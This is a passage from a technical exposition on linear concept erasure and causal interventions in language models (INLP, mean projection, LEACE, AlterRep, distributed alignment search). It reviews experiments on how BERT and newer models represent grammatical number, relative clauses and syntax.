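INLP deletes more than it needs to because it follows the directions that classifiers happen to use. Suppose the average values on two neurons are (0, 0) for singular nouns and (2, 1) for plural nouns, and the first classifier uses only neuron 1. After INLP deletes that neuron, the averages on neuron 2 still differ (0 and 1), so a second classifier can use it, and INLP deletes it too, leaving neither neuron.

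Mean projection removes each vector's component along the line joining the two averages, here the direction (2, 1)/√5. This moves both averages to (0, 0) and leaves the component along the perpendicular direction, (1, −2)/√5, unchanged. With more than two labels, the method removes one direction per label, from the average of all other words to the average of words with that label. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single mean projection hid gender in static vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

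*LEACE* (2023) explains why averages are the right target. A linear classifier computes scores b + Wr, and its training minimises a loss L, which is usually convex. For a convex loss, the average loss over the words with label z is at least the loss at their average vector μ_z:

E[ L(b + Wr, z) | z ] ≥ L(b + Wμ_z, z).

If every label has the same average vector μ, the right-hand side is the loss of a classifier that always outputs b + Wμ, so no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer. The paper also proves the converse, that if no linear classifier can do better than a constant answer, every label has the same average vector.

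Many edits make the averages equal, including setting every vector to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the linear edit, with a constant shift allowed, that does so with the smallest average squared change. For a feature with two values, let δ be the difference between the two averages, μ the overall average, and Σ the table of how the neurons vary together. If Σ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

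r′ = r − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(r − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

Mean projection uses the simpler formula r′ = r − δ · (δᵀr)/(δᵀδ). Mean projection and LEACE both move each vector only along δ, but in LEACE the distance also depends on the correlations between neurons. For k labels, both methods need at most k − 1 independent directions, because the differences between each label's average vector and the overall average sum to zero when weighted by label frequency.

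The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the earlier example, singular nouns are at 0 and plural nouns are at −1 or 1. If the plural nouns are evenly split, both groups average 0, so LEACE changes nothing.

It also applies only to the dataset as a whole, a limit that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines. Suppose plural animal nouns lie at 1 and singular ones at −1, while plural tool nouns lie at −1 and singular ones at 1. If the four groups are the same size, plural and singular nouns have the same average overall, but a linear classifier that sees only animal nouns could still predict grammatical number perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues had noted the same problem with INLP.

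### A second look at amnesic probing

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the six experiments with all three methods. Each method reduced a linear probe's accuracy to about the level of guessing. The table shows how often BERT then predicted the right word when that word was visible in the input, followed by its accuracy after deleting the same number of random directions instead. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any deletion.

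| Method | Dependency labels | Fine tags | Coarse tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

For fine tags, INLP removed 765 of 768 dimensions and did less harm than random deletion, so it failed the control. It also failed for dependency labels. Mean projection and LEACE passed in all three cases. For fine tags, each removed 45 directions, and deleting 45 random directions had almost no effect.

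The comparison is harder on INLP than it looks, because its directions overlap and random ones almost never do. Deleting 765 random directions leaves three dimensions. INLP's 765 directions reduced the rank of the vectors in the test set by 617, from 739 to 122. The vectors also stayed closer to the originals after INLP, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37 compared with 0.05 after random deletion. (On this scale, 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.)

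A fairer control would match the rank by deleting about 617 random directions. This would probably also do much less harm than INLP did, since deleting 585 in the original experiment still left 56.5% accuracy. The ranks are approximate, however. For coarse tags, the measured rank rose by 17 after mean projection. A projection cannot increase rank, so rounding must have affected the count.

INLP is still not a good tool for this question, because it deletes several hundred dimensions, which makes it hard to say how much of the damage comes from losing word class. When the labels were restored, accuracy on fine tags recovered to 92.2% after INLP but to 96.8% after either of the other methods. This suggests that INLP also removes other information.

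The masked test gave similar results. BERT's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 34.2% when mean projection removed the fine tags, and to 37.6% when LEACE removed them. After random deletion, it was about 56.6%. BERT therefore uses linear information about word class to predict words. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report only one run of each experiment, but differences of about 20 points are unlikely to be noise.

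LEACE needs up to 44 independent directions for these tags, but Hernandez and Andreas's probes needed only 10 in the last layer. LEACE can need more because it has to remove every difference between the tags' average representations, whereas a probe can be accurate without distinguishing rare tags or using redundant directions.

### Deleting word class from other layers

Information deleted from an early layer can reappear in later ones. Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one layer and trained new probes on the layers above. When BERT could see the word and the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual, compared with 17 to 46 points after deletions in higher layers. The early layers must have kept other traces of word class, in the same vector or at neighbouring words, from which later layers could recover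 it.

*LEACE* describes a similar experiment on BERT with 18 word-class tags. LEACE reduced the rank of the vectors by 17 and INLP by 360. Deletions with LEACE hardly changed word prediction up to layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. With INLP, the largest drop came at layer 6, which probably reflects general damage. Elazar and colleagues, who subtracted the effect of random deletion, had also found the largest effect at layer 11 when the words were visible. When they masked the words, deletions around layer 3 and at layer 12 had the largest effect.

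In larger models, the same paper removed information about word class from every layer in turn, fitting each deletion to vectors that the earlier deletions had changed. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA (2023), this raised prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69.

In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the error rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequency alone. Losing word class shouldn't make a model worse than guessing this way, so the deletions must have disrupted something else too. Each edit is the smallest possible for its layer, but together the edits may give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

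### Where BERT uses grammatical number

Word prediction draws on many kinds of information, so you can't tell from a drop in accuracy exactly what BERT has lost. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that depends directly on the deleted feature. They used INLP to remove number from BERT and tested whether it could still choose the right verb form in sentences from Wikipedia. They deleted number either at the subject noun or at the masked verb, in one layer at a time. The table shows how many points agreement accuracy fell.

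| Layer | Number deleted at the noun | Number deleted at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Deleting the same number of random directions cost at most 1 point in any of these layers.

The pattern shows that information about grammatical number moves from the noun to the verb. BERT's prediction depends only on the final vector at the verb's position, so the noun's number has to reach that position first. Deleting number at the noun makes predictions worse up to layer 8, though much less in layers 7 and 8 than in earlier layers. From layer 9 on, deleting it there no longer matters. Deleting number at the verb has little effect before layer 9, because later layers can restore it.

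At layer 8, deleting number at either the noun or the verb lowers accuracy by 4 points or less. By then, both positions probably encode number, and other words in the sentence may too. To test this, Lasri and colleagues blocked attention, which BERT uses to mix information between positions. Stopping the verb from attending to the noun lowered accuracy by only about 10 points, even across many layers. Stopping every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40 points, so most of the information reaches the verb through other words.

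BERT also uses different directions for the grammatical number of nouns and of verbs. Its predictions did not get worse when Lasri and colleagues deleted directions learned from verbs at the noun, or directions learned from nouns at the masked verb. This result, from a larger set of natural sentences, agrees with the separate effects of nounspace and verbspace. It also suggests that INLP was unlikely to be simply damaging the vectors, since deletions using the wrong word class were often as large as those using the right one.

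In BERT's first six layers, the noun and verb directions are roughly opposite. Lasri and colleagues suggest that ambiguous words may be the reason, since a form like *hit* can be a singular noun or a plural verb.

A probe trained on nouns and verbs together predicted the number of both almost perfectly. Deleting the directions it had learned harmed agreement when done at the noun but had little effect at the masked verb. This suggests that the probe predicted verb number from directions that BERT mostly doesn't use for this task.

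From layer 1 up, INLP deleted between 13 and 70 directions per layer to remove grammatical number, which has only two values. These counts don't measure how many dimensions number occupies, because LEACE can stop linear classifiers from detecting any two-valued feature by deleting one direction.

### How much of a feature one subspace holds

Deleting a subspace can lower accuracy even if the subspace holds only part of a feature or also holds other information. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose separate measures for these possibilities. They split each vector into the part inside the subspace and the rest, then use the model's own predictions, instead of a probe's, to measure what each part reveals about the next word.

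Correlations between features make it difficult to remove all information about one of them. Suppose a model only ever produces *walk* in the plural and *go* in the singular. One can then infer the number from the choice of verb, even after the number direction is perfectly deleted. If 70% of the verbs are *goes* and 30% are *walk*, the rest of the vector still contains all 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing that information would also require deleting the difference in meaning between the two verbs.

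Guerner and colleagues avoid the problem by combining the subspace part of one vector with the remainder of another, chosen independently. This breaks the correlation between verb and number. They then compute four scores, which would all be 1 for an ideal subspace. These are the results for the number of English verbs, with a single direction found by LEACE:

| Score | What it measures | GPT-2 large | Llama 2 |
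|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Share of the information about number that deletion removes | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Encapsulation | Share that the subspace provides by itself | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Containment | How little the subspace reveals about the next word apart from its number | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Stability | Share of the other information about the next word that survives deletion | 1.00 | 1.05 |

So one direction out of more than a thousand provides about half the information about number, and deleting it does almost no other damage. (Stability can exceed 1 because the score compares recombined vectors with real ones.) The direction for the gender of French adjectives in a smaller GPT-2 model did less well, with 0.57 for erasure and 0.34 for encapsulation.

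The scores don't show why about a quarter of the information about number survives deletion. Guerner and colleagues suggest that correlations may have caused LEACE to pick the wrong direction, or that the models may encode part of the feature nonlinearly. They didn't measure number in BERT. If BERT is similar, experiments that delete number with LEACE would underestimate how much the model relies on it.

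## Evidence from changing a feature's value inside its subspace

Researchers can change a feature's value instead of deleting it, for example by turning singular into plural in a word's vector. If the model uses the feature, its predictions should change in the way grammar requires. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. They edited eight directions in the vector at a masked verb so that it represented the verb as inside a relative clause, and BERT became more likely to match the verb to the wrong noun. The edit had this effect only in the middle layers, although probes could detect the feature in every layer above the word layer. Later studies learn the directions from the effects of such edits. In multilingual models, a direction learned from one language often works in another.

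### Why reversing a feature tests more than deleting it

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out the view of causation behind these experiments, which is that X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Deleting a feature and reversing it are both such changes, but reversal gives a more specific prediction. Deleting number should leave the model unable to choose between *is* and *are*, but general damage to the vector could have the same result. Reversing number should make the model prefer the wrong verb, which random damage is unlikely to do consistently.

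In the earlier example of deletion, the vector at a masked verb is (2, 1, 1) and number lies along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Subtracting the part along u once deletes number, and subtracting it twice reverses number:

(2, 1, 1) − 2 × (1.5, 1.5, 0) = (−1, −2, 1).

| Word | Score before | Number deleted | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| is | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| often | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Reversal swaps the scores of *is* and *are*, and therefore their probabilities. Their total probability stays at .74, whereas deletion lowered it to .55, so in this example reversal also avoids the side effect of softmax.

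If a model has encoded a feature wrongly, an edit that corrects it should improve the model's accuracy. General damage from the edit is unlikely to explain such an improvement.

### How AlterRep works

Ravfogel and colleagues call their method AlterRep. It starts with INLP, which supplies m perpendicular directions w₁, …, w_m of length 1. Each comes from a linear classifier that separates the two values of the feature, and together they span the feature's subspace. Any vector h then splits into

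h = h_N + (h·w₁) w₁ + … + (h·w_m) w_m,

where h_N is the part that null-space projection would keep. AlterRep leaves h_N alone and gives all the other parts the same sign. This produces two counterfactual representations, one for each value of the feature:

h⁺ = h_N + α Σᵢ |h·wᵢ| wᵢ

h⁻ = h_N − α Σᵢ |h·wᵢ| wᵢ

Parts of h that already have the right sign keep it, and the others flip. If α is 1, each flipped part keeps its original size, and a larger α exaggerates the feature. Because the directions are perpendicular, wᵢ·h⁺ equals α|h·wᵢ|. Every classifier therefore assigns h⁺ to the positive class and, by the same reasoning, h⁻ to the negative class.

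For example, suppose there are two neurons, the feature has a single direction, w = (0.6, 0.8), and a word has the vector h = (1, −2).

| Vector | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot product with w |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Feature deleted | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0 |
| h⁺ with α = 1 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 1 |
| h⁺ with α = 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| h⁻ with α = 4 | −0.8 | −4.4 | −4 |

The part at right angles to w is (1.6, −1.2) in all five vectors. Since α multiplies the original value, the edit is small for a word near the boundary. For example, a dot product of −0.1 would become only 0.4.

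### Relative clauses in BERT

A relative clause describes a noun, as *that the officers love* does in *The skater that the officers love is happy*. To predict *is*, a model has to match the verb to *skater* rather than to the attractor *officers*. It can do this by encoding that the verb is outside the clause. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore used "inside a relative clause" as their feature. If BERT uses this feature as grammar requires, h⁺ at the masked verb should make *are* more likely, and h⁻ should make it less likely.

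The classifiers' training data had 4,800 sentences for each of five types of relative clause. The types differed in whether the clause was passive, whether it contained *that*, and whether the noun it described was its subject or its object. Comparison sentences used nearly the same words without a relative clause, such as *My cousin liked the book and hated movies* for *My cousin that liked the book hated movies*. Because *book* appeared both inside and outside a relative clause, the classifiers couldn't rely on the word itself. All the verbs were in the past tense, to keep information about agreement out of the subspace. The subspace had 8 dimensions, and α was 4.

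The test used 1,750 sentences per construction, with *is* or *are* as the masked verb. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the vector at that position in one layer, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured

P(error) = P(wrong verb) / [P(wrong verb) + P(correct verb)].

This measure ignores every word except *is* and *are*, so a drop in the probability of both verbs doesn't count as an error.

In BERT-base, the probability of error in sentences with an attractor was 8% before any edit. The edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers, mainly layers 5 to 8 of 12.

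| Edit | Sentences with an attractor | Largest change in P(error) | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| h⁺ (verb inside the clause) | All | +14 points | 7 |
| h⁻ (verb outside the clause) | All | −2 points | 6 |
| h⁻ (verb outside the clause) | Those BERT had got wrong | −16 points | 6 |

The 2-point improvement is within the margin of error, but BERT's verb choice was already correct 95% of the time, leaving little room to improve. The edit corrected up to 30% of BERT's errors.

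In every layer above the word layer, probes could tell with over 90% accuracy whether a word was inside a relative clause, but edits in the early and late layers didn't change the verb as grammar predicts. BERT may use the clause boundary in layers 5 to 8 to determine which noun the verb should match, at about the time the noun's number reaches the verb. This timing fits the deletion experiments of Lasri and colleagues, in which number at the masked verb began to matter at layer 9.

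The best evidence that the edits didn't just damage the vectors comes from sentences in which the position of the clause boundary doesn't affect the correct verb. In *The skater that the officer loves is happy*, both nouns are singular, so the verb should be *is* wherever the clause ends. The edits had no significant effect on such sentences, or on sentences without a relative clause, although damage should have caused errors there too. Ravfogel and colleagues also edited vectors inside ten random eight-dimensional subspaces. Some of these edits slightly changed the probability of error, but not in the predicted pattern. This control is weaker because edits in a random subspace may not move the vector as far. With α raised to 8, errors increased somewhat even in the sentences that should be unaffected, perhaps because the edited vectors were too unlike any that BERT normally produces.

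Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on the other types, though less well. BERT thus seems to represent clause boundaries partly in a way shared across types and partly in a way specific to each type.

Even the most effective edit raised the probability of error to only about 22%, so on average BERT still favoured the correct verb. One likely reason is that the edit changes the vector at a single position, while the vectors of the other words still mark the clause correctly. BERT may also encode some of the boundary nonlinearly. Ravfogel and colleagues advise caution in interpreting results from layers where their edits had no effect, since later nonlinear layers could transform the edited vector in ways a linear method doesn't account for.

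In BERT-large, the edits worked in layers 12 to 17 of 24. In versions with four or eight layers, random edits caused larger changes than in BERT-base, but in one or two layers h⁺ still raised the probability of error more than random edits did, as expected, and h⁻ did not. In a two-layer version, the edits had no effect beyond that of random edits.

### Correcting an LSTM's mistakes

ELMo consists of LSTMs, and an earlier experiment changed grammatical number in a smaller LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, found that when this model chose the wrong verb, it had often encoded number poorly from the start, at the subject noun. They therefore stopped the model just after the subject, used a probe to predict the verb's number, and moved the model's activations h slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error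 E:

h_new = h − 0.5 ∂E/∂h.

The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. Its accuracy on an agreement task rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense sentences with the same grammar. There were only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain was just three more correct answers. The second gain is more convincing because it was 18 more correct answers out of 369.

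After *An official estimate issued in 2003*, the model originally gave *suggest* a slightly higher score than *suggests*. The edit reversed this and hardly changed the scores of the words between *estimate* and the verb. Probes on later words showed that the correction persisted and, in some parts of the network, grew stronger.

The edit requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical way to improve a model, but it shows that this LSTM uses directions that the probe detects. Giulianelli and colleagues also found that probes trained at the subject worked poorly on the words between subject and verb. The model's encoding of grammatical number changes over the course of the sentence, so an edit has to suit its position.

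### Changing BERT's dependency tree

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) tested whether BERT uses the tree distances that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe measures. They chose sentences with two possible trees, such as *The woman saw the boy and the dog … falling*. The missing verb is *was* if only the dog was falling, and *were* if the woman saw both the boy and the dog falling.

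Researchers trained a probe, then kept it fixed while an optimiser changed BERT's vectors until the probe's error for one of a sentence's two possible parse trees stopped falling. In BERT-large, edits made with distance probes shifted the model's verb predictions in the expected direction. With the best probe, a three-layer neural network, edits in layers 4 to 21 towards the parse that takes a plural verb made plural verbs more likely than edits towards the singular parse did. Similar edits could make BERT expect either an adverb or a noun after *When the dog scratched the vet*.

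Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect. BERT may therefore use something like the distances between words in the syntax tree but not their depths. In a version of BERT trained further to answer questions, the probes still recovered the trees well, but edits had little effect on the answers.

These results support Hewitt and Manning's suggestion that tree distance helps a model choose the right verb form. They are less direct evidence for a linear subspace, because the three-layer probe worked better than the linear one. Even the linear probe's edits may leave its subspace. The gradient of the probe's error lies in that subspace, but Tucker and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, whose steps don't follow the gradient's direction exactly.

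### Distributed alignment search

AlterRep edits the directions that classifiers read, which may not be the ones the model uses, as Lasri and colleagues found for verb number in BERT. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, avoid the problem by learning the directions from their effect on the output. Their method, distributed alignment search or DAS, works as follows:

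1. State how the model might solve the task, using a variable such as the subject's number.
2. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, in which the variable may have different values.
3. Replace the part of the base's vector inside a trial subspace with the corresponding part of the source's vector.
4. Compare the output with the one that the hypothesis predicts, and use gradient descent to adjust the subspace. The model itself doesn't change.

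For a single direction a of length 1, the edited vector is

h_new = h_base + (a·h_source − a·h_base) a.

If *The dog* is the base and *The dogs* is the source, successfully swapping number would make the model continue *The dog* with *bark*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as a form of activation patching along new axes. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another.

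Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for new axes with a network that should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the neurons' values sum to more than 1.8.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| 1 and 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

Changing the first input from 0 to 1 should turn "false" into "true". Copying only neuron 1 from the lower row to the upper one gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer remains "false". Copying the part along (0.94, 0.34), the direction that encodes the first input, gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer changes to "true".

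They also applied DAS to a BERT-base model trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in one word, such as *taxi* and *car*, and about half of the pairs contained a negation, which reverses the answer. They hypothesized that BERT stores two yes-or-no facts, whether one word implies the other and whether there is a negation. In layer 9, swapping values in two 256-dimensional subspaces always had the predicted effect, while swapping the values of the most closely matching single neurons had it only 51% of the time.

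In DAS, the researcher sets the number of dimensions in advance, so the method doesn't search for the smallest subspace. In this experiment, 64-dimensional subspaces already succeeded 96% of the time, and Geiger and colleagues report no results for smaller ones. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version called Boundless DAS, which learns the number of dimensions along with the directions.

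A subspace that passes the test may hold more than the intended feature. Geiger and colleagues could split the subspace for "one word implies the other" almost perfectly into two parts that identified the two words. BERT had apparently stored the words themselves there rather than whether one implied the other.

The search can have some success even in an untrained network with random weights. Swaps worked no more often than chance when the hidden layer was small, but the success rate rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because the search covered many more random connections.

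### Can a swap work through an unused pathway?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that DAS can change a model's output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In its simplest example, a network turns an input x into three neurons with the values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, which equals x. Only neuron 3 carries x to the output, because neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2, which could affect it, is always 0.

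Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 3. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the base vector from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the same output as if the input had been changed to 3, although neuron 3 still holds its old value. The swap has used the difference in neuron 1 between the two inputs, which has no effect on the output by itself, to activate neuron 2.

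Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given *When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*, the model should predict *Mary*. The model uses information about which name came first, so swapping that information should make it favour *John*. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A 100% reduction means the preference is gone, and a larger one means the model favours the wrong name on average.

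| What they swapped in layer 8 | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All the feed-forward neurons | −8% |
| One learned direction among them | 47% |
| The part of that direction that later steps can read | 13.5% |
| The part that later steps can't read | 0% |
| The whole representation | 124% |
| One learned direction in the representation | 141% |

Swapping all the feed-forward neurons slightly strengthened the right preference, so this part of the model doesn't normally help pass on the position of the names. Yet swapping along one direction within it had a large effect, most of which disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that isn't passed to later steps. Feed-forward neurons are especially prone to this problem because the layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues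 consider swaps in the representation itself less risky, and further experiments confirmed that the model uses the direction they found there.

Whether such a swap is an illusion depends partly on how we describe the network. In the three-neuron example, we can replace the axes of neurons 1 and 2 with (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. The vector (x, 0, x) has equal components along these new axes, and those components contribute x and −x to the output. Described this way, the network has three working pathways, two of which normally cancel out, and the swap changes one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the two descriptions are equivalent. But their results suggest that almost every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts of a model would contain such a cancelling pair, and they find it implausible that all of these pairs are real parts of the mechanism.

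Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, respond that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the proposed test could reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves accept. Wu and colleagues attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

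*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the effect of a learned swap with the effect of swapping the whole vector. If only the learned swap changes the output, the network may not produce that effect on its own. Checking for unusually large edits wouldn't reveal the problem, because a swap along one direction never moves the vector further than swapping the whole vector does. The comparison isn't decisive, though, because the paper notes that the direction Makelov and colleagues validated also had a larger effect than swapping the whole representation.

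The objection applies less to the relative-clause experiment. Ravfogel and colleagues chose their directions by how well they predicted a label, without using BERT's output, so the search couldn't favour a direction for changing that output through an unused pathway. They also edited representations rather than feed-forward neurons. But with an α of 4, their edits could still have activated a pathway that ordinary vectors don't activate.

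### Plural and singular in newer models

Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to find features in Pythia-70M for plural nouns, plural subjects and an upcoming plural verb. After *the men in the park*, the model normally produces a plural verb such as *are*. When they removed the plural features from *men*, it produced singular verbs, and when they added plural features to singular subjects, it produced plural verbs. The corresponding singular features steered the verb less well. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results. In Pythia-70M, changing some of the plural-noun features had no effect on the verb, which is another sign that a model doesn't use everything a probe could read.

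AlterRep with an α of 1 flips the sign of a feature's value, which suits features whose two values lie on opposite sides of zero. It is less well suited to number if a model marks plural and leaves singular unmarked. Suppose plural nouns have the value 1 along some direction and singular nouns have the value 0. Flipping the sign would give a plural noun the value −1, which no ordinary noun has, and would leave a singular noun at 0. A swap would work in both directions because it copies the value from a real word.

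Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, asked whether the directions for number also work for nouns that a model has learned from pictures. They used two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both text and images, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Before teaching the model any new words, they used sentences with real nouns to find number directions by four methods, including DAS and a linear probe. They measured each edit by

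log [ (P(old verb) / P(new verb)) before × (P(new verb) / P(old verb)) after ],

which is 0 if the edit has no effect. If *is* was nine times as likely as *are* before the edit and *are* is nine times as likely afterwards, the score is log 81 ≈ 4.4.

They then taught the model pairs of invented nouns by training only the new words' vectors. The model learned some pairs from pictures of one or several imaginary creatures, with captions that gave no clue to number, and others from sentences whose verbs or determiners showed the noun's number. In both cases the model chose the right verb for the new nouns more often than chance, though less often than for real nouns.

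The edits found earlier also worked on the new nouns, and those found with DAS had the largest effects. The effects didn't differ significantly between nouns learned from pictures and nouns learned from text (p = 0.65). Nouns learned from pictures seem to use the existing mechanism for agreement, although this doesn't prove that the model treats both groups identically. The nouns learned from pictures had never appeared with a verb that revealed their number, so the direction for number can't simply be a record of which verbs each noun has appeared with.

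### Moving a direction between languages

Chi and colleagues had shown that structural probes transfer between languages, but not whether a model uses what the languages share. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, tested this with DAS in four newer models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They learned a single direction from sentence pairs in one language, then swapped values along it in another. For example, if a model uses the same direction in English and Italian, one learned from *The man near the cabinet is* and *The men near the cabinet are* should also change the Italian verb from *è* to *sono*.

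The experiments covered 15 languages, but not every construction in every language, because Chinese, for instance, doesn't mark number on verbs. The three constructions were subject-verb agreement, the gender of pronouns (*Mary lied because she*), and questions with a missing object (*I know what she saw*). For all three, directions transferred between languages significantly better than in the controls. One control paired the same contexts with unrelated words, such as *dog* and *run* in place of *is* and *are*. Another applied a direction learned for one construction to a different construction.

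Transfer to Italian also makes it less likely that DAS found a direction that just happens to push the model from *is* to *are*. Such a direction would have no obvious reason to work on *è* and *sono*, which the search did not use.

Swaps were most effective in early layers at the subject, in middle layers at the words between subject and verb, and in late layers just before the verb. Lasri and colleagues had seen information about grammatical number move from noun to verb in a similar way in BERT.

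Directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar, at every position tested. Shared language family predicted transfer less reliably, and model size had no significant effect by itself. Some languages were both good sources and good recipients of transfer, and these tended to be most similar to the others in the sample. That finding is tentative because it rests on only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

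All the sentences came from templates, and the sample overrepresents widely spoken languages. Boguraev and colleagues also note that a successful swap doesn't fully explain the mechanism. For example, English distinguishes only singular from plural, while Arabic also has a form for exactly two. A direction learned from English might work less well in Arabic, but that wouldn't show how the model represents the extra form.
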